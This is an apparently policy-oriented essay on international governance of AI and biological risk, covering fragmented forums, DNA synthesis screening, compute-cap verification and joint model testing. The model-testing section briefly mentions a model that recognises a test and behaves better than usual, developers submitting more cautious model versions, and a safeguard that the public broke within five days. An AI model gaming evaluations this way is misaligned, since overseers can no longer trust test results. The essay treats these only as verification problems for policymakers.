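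**Duplicated work.** Kenya took part in the G7 discussions at Évian, helped to found both the institute network and WAICO, and is a party to the BWC. Between mid-June and the end of August 2026, its officials had meetings to attend in Évian, Geneva, Shanghai and Geneva again. A small foreign ministry may have one official covering all the subjects that a large ministry divides among separate teams, and that official must skip some meetings or attend unprepared. Companies in poorer countries face a related problem, since they may have to certify the same product under several sets of rules. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) proposes common evaluation methods so that a developer can prove compliance once.

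Fragmentation can leave gaps because each body can assume that a problem on the border of its subject belongs to another. AI negotiators mostly come from digital and economic ministries, while disarmament diplomats handle biological weapons and health officials handle disease.

### What fragmentation makes possible

A single world authority on AI might well be worse than fragmented forums. In a 2011 study of climate policy, Keohane and Victor argued that a loose set of institutions can adapt more easily than one comprehensive treaty. Governments still know little about which AI safeguards work, so it is useful to try several. In the G7 process, which is one such experiment, companies report voluntarily, and ministers revised the questions in May 2026 after the first round. Separate experiments can also converge without international negotiation. Tanner and colleagues report that officials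 in New York and California have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident.

Overlapping bodies also make cooperation somewhat less dependent on any one of them. After the United States refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, its government testers stayed in the institute network. If the UN General Assembly lets the Global Dialogue lapse after the New York meeting, governments will still have other places to meet.

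The biggest advantage of fragmented forums is that no country can veto everything. Russia blocked the agenda of the BWC's annual meeting in December 2025, but it cannot do the same in the G7 or the institute network, where it has no seat. The United States and China set up their incident channel without seeking other countries' approval. The disadvantage is that a forum's rules usually do not bind countries outside it.

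### Who has authority over biological risk

Suppose someone uses an open-weight chatbot from China to plan an experiment, an American design tool to alter a virus, and a supplier in a third country to make the DNA. Who could intervene at each step?

No international body has clear authority over an openly released biological design tool. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans weapons that people might make with the tool but does not clearly cover the software. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Evo 2, the genome model used to design phages, took about 2 × 10^24 operations, but it generates DNA, so it probably falls outside that definition. The Australia Group, in which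 42 countries and the EU coordinate export controls on biological and chemical goods, covers some software for machines that make DNA. But it generally exempts anything already public, which would include published weights, and neither China nor Russia is a member.

A developer that sells a powerful general-purpose model in Europe has to assess its severe risks, and the EU's AI Office can demand the records of that assessment. Under the code of practice that several leading developers have signed, those risks include help with biological weapons. This is probably the strongest legal power that any foreign authority has over an American company's biological tests. But the office must protect trade secrets, and nothing requires it to inform the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention. The American institute sees some models before release through voluntary agreements with developers. The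 UN's scientific panel cannot demand results from anyone. It listed chemical and biological misuse among the subjects where evidence is lacking, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026).

No treaty specifically requires suppliers of synthetic DNA to check what a customer has ordered or who the customer is. An international technical standard describes how to make these checks, and an industry consortium has promised to make them, but both are voluntary. A supplier that refuses a suspicious order does not have to report it to any international body, and the customer can try another supplier. The World Health Organization becomes involved when people fall ill, and the United States left it in January 2026.

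One instrument, UN Security Council Resolution 1540, covers all three steps, at least on paper. Adopted in 2004, it obliges every state, including the United States and China, to have effective laws against private groups making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials. No government has to ratify it for it to be binding. Governments could reasonably read it as a duty to supervise design tools and DNA suppliers. But the resolution was written long before such tools existed, each state decides which laws are effective, and the committee that reviews their reports can't punish states.

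The main gap is between offices that each see one part of the problem. A testing institute may know that a new model is good at virology, but the firms that should screen certain orders more closely may never hear of it. Closing that gap does not require a new treaty. The AI institutes could agree to alert biosecurity officials when a model crosses a threshold, and the scientific committee that BWC parties are discussing could invite some of the UN panel's members to its meetings.

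The UN's plan for connecting forums, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", might be a place to arrange this. Chatham House, which supports the plan, suggests starting with small coalitions on subjects such as watermarks, deepfakes and AI-generated abuse images, but does not list biology. Costa Rica's proposal for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027 would help more, because it includes shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. If governments agreed there that a dangerous discovery about a released model must be reported, Washington and Beijing could use the same definition.

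### Few negotiators or many

News of AI-designed phages in August 2026 led to calls for a treaty, which Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismissed as "disconnected from reality". He argues that the parties to an agreement must share a fear, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis, and must all want to act on it. He also thinks there must be few of them, which makes the UN the wrong place to begin. Lewis would keep company leaders from sitting as equals with governments, because he thinks their presence "risks turning negotiations into seminars".

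Events so far have supported his third condition more than his reading of the second. He wrote that China seemed unwilling to discuss the risks of AI seriously with the United States, but within four weeks the two countries had agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel. They reached that agreement in bilateral talks, a few months after deciding to talk, while the BWC's working group has spent four years on its report.

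The need for consensus explains much of the difference. If each government independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, ten governments would all accept it about 90 per cent of the time, but the BWC's 189 parties would do so only about 15 per cent of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, because real governments influence one another and can amend the text. Voting avoids this problem, and the General Assembly used it to appoint its scientific panel over American objections. But outvoting the United States does not commit it to anything, and limits on frontier models need its commitment.

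Defenders of universal forums make three arguments. First, governments that had no part in writing a rule have less reason to enforce it, and may see it as a way for the leading AI states to protect their position. Second, agreements need wide coverage because a pathogen could come from, or reach, any of the many countries outside the main discussions on AI. Third, poorer states want access to the technology, and a universal forum is one of the few places where they can ask for it together.

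The leading countries could offer others computing power, training and reliable access to models in return for safeguards. Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most others put safety first. Two countries negotiating alone cannot make this bargain, and it would not be easy in a wider forum either. The BWC contains a similar exchange, and its parties have argued about it for decades.

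Universal negotiations can also succeed during a period of rivalry. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) cites recent UN treaties on cybercrime and the high seas. According to AZERTAC, the cybercrime convention creates a network through which governments can reach one another at any hour, which is close to what a worldwide AI incident channel would need. But such negotiations are slow. The General Assembly decided to draft the cybercrime convention in December 2019 and adopted it five years later, and it then needed 40 ratifications to take effect. At the rate of algorithmic progress given earlier, the compute needed for a given performance would fall about 180-fold in five years. A limit on training compute would therefore be obsolete before it took effect, though a duty to screen DNA orders would not.

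Lewis is therefore most persuasive about frontier training, where only a few actors matter, each has a lot to lose, and the rules would need frequent revision. He is less persuasive about biological misuse, where protection is only as strong as the weakest safeguards anywhere, and an agreement between two governments leaves out suppliers and developers in other countries. He implicitly concedes that many countries already have a treaty on the subject when he asks what would be needed to supplement it. A small group could write the first version of a safeguard, provided that it lets others join and helps them pay for the safeguard.

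His objection to including companies in negotiations has the same limit. Executives should not have a vote on rules for their own products, and the lunch at Évian looks more like lobbying than negotiation. But negotiators who exclude developers will need another way to learn what unreleased models can do.

### Can middle powers begin without the leaders?

Middle powers are countries with technical or diplomatic weight that do not lead in AI. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that some of them can gain influence because frontier AI is hard to inspect. If Washington and Beijing cannot verify each other's claims, they may need a third party to provide certification and audits or to translate between their rules. Tran finds three strategies in South Korea, Singapore and India: delaying commitments to keep access to both sides, aligning with one side on only some subjects, and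 promoting standards that both can accept.

In February 2026, India brokered a declaration that both the United States and China endorsed, which Paris had failed to do. To get both endorsements, it settled for a text that commits nobody to anything. By November it had joined Pax Silica, Washington's group on supply chains. Chatham House thinks Britain could be a broker too, since it has a strong base in safety research and talks to both governments. But Britain is also a member of Pax Silica, and Beijing may not regard it as neutral.

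A more general weakness is that brokers depend on the leading powers. Singapore would be a natural place to test American and Chinese models side by side, yet its data centres now need American licences for many of their chips. Tanner and colleagues report that, after Washington's hold on Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories want assurances that they will keep access to American frontier models. Countries this dependent on a supplier will hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses it.

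Middle powers may have more success starting an agreement that the leading powers later take over. Ireland, a small neutral country, did this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the UN, the forum that Lewis thinks unsuitable. In 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed that countries without nuclear weapons should agree not to get them. The General Assembly adopted the idea unanimously in 1961, and American and Soviet diplomats then drafted most of the treaty, which opened for signature in 1968.

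The treaty banning nuclear weapons is the opposite case. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt it, and it came into force in 2021. No state with nuclear weapons took part in the negotiations or has joined since, and the treaty has not eliminated any warheads. Its supporters hope it will make the weapons less acceptable over time.

Ireland's proposal restrained other countries, which Washington and Moscow both wanted, while the ban required Washington and Moscow to give up their own weapons. An agreement against biological misuse by private groups is closer to Ireland's proposal, and a cap on frontier training is closer to the ban. Middle powers seeking an agreement would therefore do best to start with biology.

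Other governments could do part of this without the United States and China. If the European Union, Japan, India and others required DNA suppliers that sell in their markets to screen every order, suppliers elsewhere would have a commercial reason to comply. The same governments could test American and Chinese open-weight models together and publish a common judgement. But they could not stop an American or Chinese company from releasing the next model. For that, they would have to wait for the two leading powers to take up the draft, as Ireland did in 1961.

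## What an agreement could check

Governments that want an agreement, whether it covers only biology or also frontier AI training, have to decide what they would let one another inspect. They could monitor the chips that train large models, the behaviour of finished models, or orders for the synthetic DNA used to build what was designed on a computer.

| | Large training runs | Model behaviour | DNA orders |
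|---|---|---|---|
| What members declare | Chips, data centres, planned runs | Models due for release and their test results | Suppliers, DNA-making machines, screening methods |
| What inspectors measure | Number of chips, power use, operations per run | Refusals, and ability without safeguards | Whether suppliers stop test orders |
| Signs of cheating | Missing chips, unexplained power use, whistleblowers | The public version behaves differently from the tested one | A supplier ships an order it should have stopped |
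| Secrets at risk | Weights, training methods, military computing | Hazardous questions, weak points in safeguards | Customers' unpublished designs, holes in screening |

### Counting chips

A limit on training is easiest to check through hardware. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip's serial number there and track the chip to a data centre. Members would declare how many chips they own and where they keep them, and inspectors would count the chips and compare the result with sales records. A large site is hard to hide because satellites can spot its power lines and cooling equipment. A site with 100,000 chips would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, based on the range of 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip used earlier for smuggled chips.

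The chips already in use are harder to track, because nobody has a complete list of who owns them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from November 2025, argues that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share. If inspectors undercounted a stock of 10 million chips by 1 per cent, they would miss 100,000, as many as one of the EU's planned gigafactories would hold. The draft therefore combines supply records with power data, whistleblowers, spying and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites.

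### Finding out what the chips are doing

Inspectors cannot tell from a chip count whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Network traffic gives them a clue, because large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data almost constantly, whereas small groups of chips can handle customers' requests.

Inspectors can also make a rough estimate of how many operations a developer's chips could have performed and compare it with what the developer declared. The Nvidia H100, which the draft uses as its unit, performs about 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand H100s running at half speed for 30 days would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A developer that had declared a run of 10^24 would have to explain what its chips were doing for most of the month.

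In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a stricter method. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they got the same snapshots. They would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a developer misused 1 per cent of the chips at a site, a random sample of 300 would include at least one misused chip 95 per cent of the time.

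But inspectors who can repeat part of a training run are very close to the company's most valuable secrets. A chip that reported only whether a run was within the limit would reveal much less. The draft treats such chips as still to be developed and would give inspectors continuing physical access in the meantime.

A reporting threshold is less intrusive because a developer only has to tell its government about training runs above a certain size, and may still carry them out. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10^26 operations for most models, but at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences because these can be worrying at a much smaller size. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

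### A treaty to cap training

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction. Its main limits are:

- **Above 10^24 operations**, training a new model is banned.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24**, a developer needs approval, accepts monitoring and may use only methods on an approved list.
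- **Below 10^22**, anyone may train without permission.
- **Further training of existing models** may use up to 10^23 operations.
- **Groups of more than 16 H100s**, or the equivalent, must be in monitored sites. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The treaty's limits would stop developers from training new models with as much computation as some that companies gave away in 2025. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took about 5 × 10^24. People could go on using the models they already had.

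The 16-chip limit makes secret training slow. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations, though only about 15 days to reach 10^22.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the inspections. The treaty would also ban research into better training methods, because such methods would otherwise keep weakening the limits. Inspectors would check the research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. The draft considers this practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions at first, and perhaps eventually direct action to disrupt their projects.

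The draft argues against delaying a pause because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous. It also argues that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require much more intrusive inspection.

Critics may also fear that tracking researchers and centralising computers would help authoritarian governments. The draft concedes this risk but argues that without a treaty, a few people could control a superintelligence. This reply will persuade only readers who expect someone to build one soon and be able to control it.

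The treaty would also leave the world's chips in place, so a member that withdrew could quickly break the limit. A country with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in under six hours. The draft allows this risk so that people can keep using existing AI, and it relies on other members to react in time.

Efficiency gains are a more serious weakness. At the draft's estimate of a threefold gain each year, an ability that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and an unmonitored group of 16 chips could then produce it in two weeks. Members would have to keep lowering the limits. The head of the technical body could do so immediately if there were a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both Washington and Beijing approved it. Either could let the treaty become less effective by refusing. The research ban is supposed to slow these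 gains, but it is the hardest part of the treaty to check.

A cap on training compute would do little to limit biological design tools. Evo 2 would have exceeded the cap, but Evo 1, which helped to design the phages described earlier, took only roughly 10^22 operations to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 3 × 10^21, so nobody would have needed permission to train it. The draft also deliberately exempts specialised models that it treats as safe. It is designed to prevent loss of control over AI, so governments worried about biology would need other measures.

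### How a cap would end

A government asked to accept a cap will want to know when it would be lifted. The draft treaty suggests several conditions, including a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making systems pursue the goals people intend), expert agreement that the methods work, and a single AI project under global supervision.

Finke compares seven types of condition by how well they track the danger, how easily members could verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether earlier treaties have used them. None does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify but is a poor measure of safety, and developers could spend the last year preparing to race. Governments could lift the cap after a period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident. A period without accidents under restrictions would also be poor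 evidence of what would happen without them. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness for AI is the only condition that Finke rates highly for accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. If members could not agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. The notice period is meant to give members time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts catching up.

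States do use exit clauses. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though many members do not recognise its departure.

Finke's plan has a weakness at the five-year mark, because a government that wanted to resume racing would only have to reject every proposed condition until then. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of members could approve the conditions, but that subset would have to include the United States and China, the two members most likely to disagree. The four-month notice period also favours the country with more chips. If the United States left, China could hardly make up its chip shortage in four months, so Chinese negotiators would probably want a longer period or looser export controls.

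### Testing models together

Governments could also check what finished models do. Experts from both countries could examine the same model together, or each country could test separately using an agreed method and then compare results with the other. In the institute network's first joint exercise, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on a Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Rivals would have to agree on these details before testing, or each would blame the other's method for a bad score.

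Biological tests have a further problem. A good set of hazardous questions is itself useful to an attacker, and either government might suspect the other of using the exercise to learn about weapons. American and Chinese testers could still compare safeguards without exchanging questions:

1. They agree on broad subjects, a scoring scale, and how long testers may spend trying to get around the safeguards.
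2. Each team writes its own questions in secret and gives the other a digital fingerprint of the file. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the questions but would no longer match if anyone changed one.
3. Both teams answer a shared set of harmless questions, about an organism that causes no disease, to check that they score answers the same way.
4. Each team tests models from both countries and reports only totals, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refused.
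5. If the totals differ by more than an agreed margin, scientists whom both sides trust examine a sample of the questions and answers.

With 200 questions, a refusal rate of 90 per cent would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and a rate of 66 per cent about 7. The two governments would only need to tell a strong filter from a weak one, and these margins are small enough for that.

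Step 4 would expose the test questions if the model is closed, because a developer can read whatever anyone types into its service. American testers who used a Chinese company's service would be giving that company their questions. To avoid this, the two sides could put the model and the questions on a sealed computer that releases only the totals. American, Russian and international nuclear inspectors worked on a similar idea between 1996 and 2002. Their device measured a warhead component inside a closed container and showed only a red or green light, so that inspectors could confirm what the component was without learning its design. No treaty used the device, partly because each side had to trust that nobody had tampered with it, and a sealed computer would have the same problem.

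A simpler option is for each developer to set its safeguards to block a harmless topic, which testers from the other country would then try to get the model to discuss. This would test how strong the safeguards are without revealing anything about pathogens, though they might work better on the harmless topic than on a dangerous one.

A developer could cheat by submitting a more cautious version of its model than the one it sells. Testers could catch this by opening ordinary accounts and repeating some of the harmless questions. A model that recognises a test and behaves better than usual is harder to detect. Good test results can mislead even when everyone is honest. Finke describes a safeguard that went through 3,000 hours of private testing without anyone getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within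 five days.

For open-weight models, testers would compare what each can do with its safeguards removed, which neither side needs permission to do.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen still needs physical DNA, and most laboratories buy theirs from specialised companies. Screening an order works roughly like this:

1. The supplier receives the order and runs the sequence through software that compares it with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
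2. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether the customer belongs to a real institution.
3. If the software flags the sequence, a specialist reviews the order. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to want part of a dangerous virus, so the specialist can ask about the project and for proof of authorisation.
4. The supplier then fills the order or refuses it, keeps a record and, depending on the rules, reports it to the authorities.

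How closely anyone examines an order can depend less on the danger it poses than on where the customer places it, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out. The law differs widely:

| | Legal status in late 2026 | Who must screen |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued on 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Suppliers that sell to federally funded researchers |
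| European Union | Proposed law, adoption expected in 2027 | Every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Nobody |
| China | No national guidance | Nobody, though some large suppliers screen voluntarily |

The American policy covers orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. Until now, suppliers mostly vouched for their own screening. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will instead set standards and test the screeners, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Suppliers must report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

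A university can lose its federal funding if one of its scientists buys DNA from a supplier that does not follow the U.S. screening policy, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The National Institutes of Health also used the threat of lost funding to enforce the Asilomar rules. Like that enforcement, the screening policy exempts privately funded laboratories, which carry out an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

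Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close that gap, and NTI wants Congress to merge them. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The manufacturers have a commercial reason to support it, since companies that screen now compete with others that save money by not screening. AI companies may also prefer a rule that puts most of the work on the manufacturers.

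The European proposal would allow fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's annual global revenue (Mehta and Hopkins, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026). British suppliers who follow the guidance ask customers to update their details every 18 months (*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). British ministers are considering new legislation (The Star, *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, 2026).

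In China, BGI and Tsingke, two of the largest suppliers, have joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main industry group, and say they screen to its standards. *基因合成筛查的机制及应用* (王, 孙 and 张, 2025), by three scholars at Tianjin University, urges China to build its own screening system soon. Chinese companies and academics therefore already accept screening, so Beijing would not have to adopt an American invention against its own experts' advice.

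### Where screening fails

The largest gap in screening is coverage. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without saying so, but many work in countries that have never considered screening. Zakaria and colleagues warn that very demanding rules could drive such suppliers away, and propose starting with basic checks. A free screening tool already exists. Its developers based it in Switzerland so that no single country would appear to control it, which should make it easier for Beijing to accept.

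Benchtop machines print DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, bypassing the supplier. The new American policy requires them to block any job that an approved screener has not authorised. But this applies only to new machines, according to Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but doesn't require it.

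A buyer can also split an order among several suppliers, none of whom sees the whole. Tools that look for patterns across orders are at an early stage and would work best if suppliers in different countries shared information. Mehta and Hopkins think mistrust between the United States and China discourages such sharing.

Researchers have found that screening software was worse at detecting sequences redesigned by AI, and that updating the software restored much of the lost detection. Any agreement would therefore have to require regular updates, because a fixed list of sequences would soon be out of date.

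Compliance is unusually easy to check. Officials can place realistic test orders under invented names and see which suppliers ship them. A supplier that misses half of such orders has about one chance in a thousand of stopping ten in a row. Inspectors would not need to enter a laboratory, and the tests would not reveal other customers' designs.

Publishing each supplier's screening results would show terrorists where to place orders. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want enough secrecy that an attacker cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. Governments could share the names of failing suppliers privately and publish only national totals.

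### Limiting hazardous biological data

Governments could also restrict the data used to train biological design tools. The most worrying data connect changes in a pathogen's genes to changes in traits such as how easily it spreads. So far such limits have been voluntary, as when Evo's developers left certain viruses out of its training data.

An agreement could classify data by risk, much as biosafety levels classify laboratories. Most data would stay public. Approved scientists would use the most hazardous data on secure computers but could not download it. Members would declare which laboratories produce such data, and inspectors would check who had access.

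These limits would work mainly for new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public. Cheating would also be hard to detect. A valuable dataset may fit on a memory stick, and a model doesn't come with a reliable record of its training data. Inspectors could test a model for knowledge it should not have, but that knowledge might have been derived from legal data. Some of the most sensitive data would come from military biodefence laboratories, which governments would be especially reluctant to open to inspectors.

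Restrictions could also slow medical research, because scientists need to share the genomes of new viruses quickly during an outbreak. Developing countries, citing Article X of the BWC, already complain that richer ones withhold biological knowledge. A narrow rule covering a few kinds of experiment would attract much less opposition than a general limit on pathogen data.

### Ranking the candidate agreements

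The table ranks six possible agreements by feasibility, using the four tests set out at the beginning. The ranking does not account for how much good each agreement would do.

| Rank | Agreement | Would states sign? | Could anyone check? | Right actors? | Keeps pace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incident warning | Two already have, in outline | Partly | The two leaders only | Yes |
| 2 | Universal DNA screening standard | Probably | Yes | Partly, with over 700 suppliers | Yes, if updated |
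| 3 | Shared model tests | Probably, for open models | Partly | Most leading developers | Only with new tests |
| 4 | Limits on hazardous biological data | Perhaps, if narrow | Hardly | Partly | For new data only |
| 5 | Verified BWC | Not soon | Partly | States more than private groups | Yes |
| 6 | Cap on frontier training | Not now | Yes, for large sites | Yes, at first | Poorly |

**Incident warning** ranks first because Washington and Beijing have already agreed to it and it requires little of them. The existing agreement is the only reason it ranks above DNA screening. Neither government can be sure that the other will report an accident, but one that receives no warning is no worse off than before. Incident warning would prevent the least harm, because it doesn't limit what either country builds.

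A universal DNA screening standard is the most promising agreement not yet made. Most of the companies it would restrict want the rule, it would not slow the AI race, and officials could check compliance by placing test orders. It might not need a treaty at first. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30 to 40 per cent of purchases worldwide, and that a rule for the whole American market could reach about half of all orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. Coverage is the weak point, so richer countries would have to help small suppliers pay for screening.

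**Shared model tests** rank third because they measure a danger without obliging anyone to reduce it. US officials have already talked about exchanging testing methods with China, and open models would be an easy place to start. But tests go out of date within months, and testing closed models would require either trust or a sealed computer. If the two governments exchanged results regularly, they would have a better basis for every other agreement on this list.

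**Limits on hazardous biological data** could delay the most dangerous design tools, and relatively few laboratories produce the relevant data. These limits rank below shared tests because a violation would leave little trace, but above a verified BWC because a small group of countries that fund most of the work could begin without waiting for the treaty's 189 parties.

**A verified Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)** would have the strongest legal basis, and its ban on purposes would not go out of date. But the parties are unlikely to agree on inspections before 2032, and the results would often be inconclusive. The convention is also aimed mainly at governments, whereas the new danger from AI comes largely from private groups.

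**A cap on frontier training** ranks last because it would require the United States and China to give up what they are competing for, and because efficiency gains would weaken it every year. Inspectors could, however, check large sites more easily than they could find a secret weapons laboratory. If a serious accident convinced both governments that they might lose control of AI, they might quickly agree to a cap, and it could then rank much higher. It would be much easier to enforce if they had already counted the chips.
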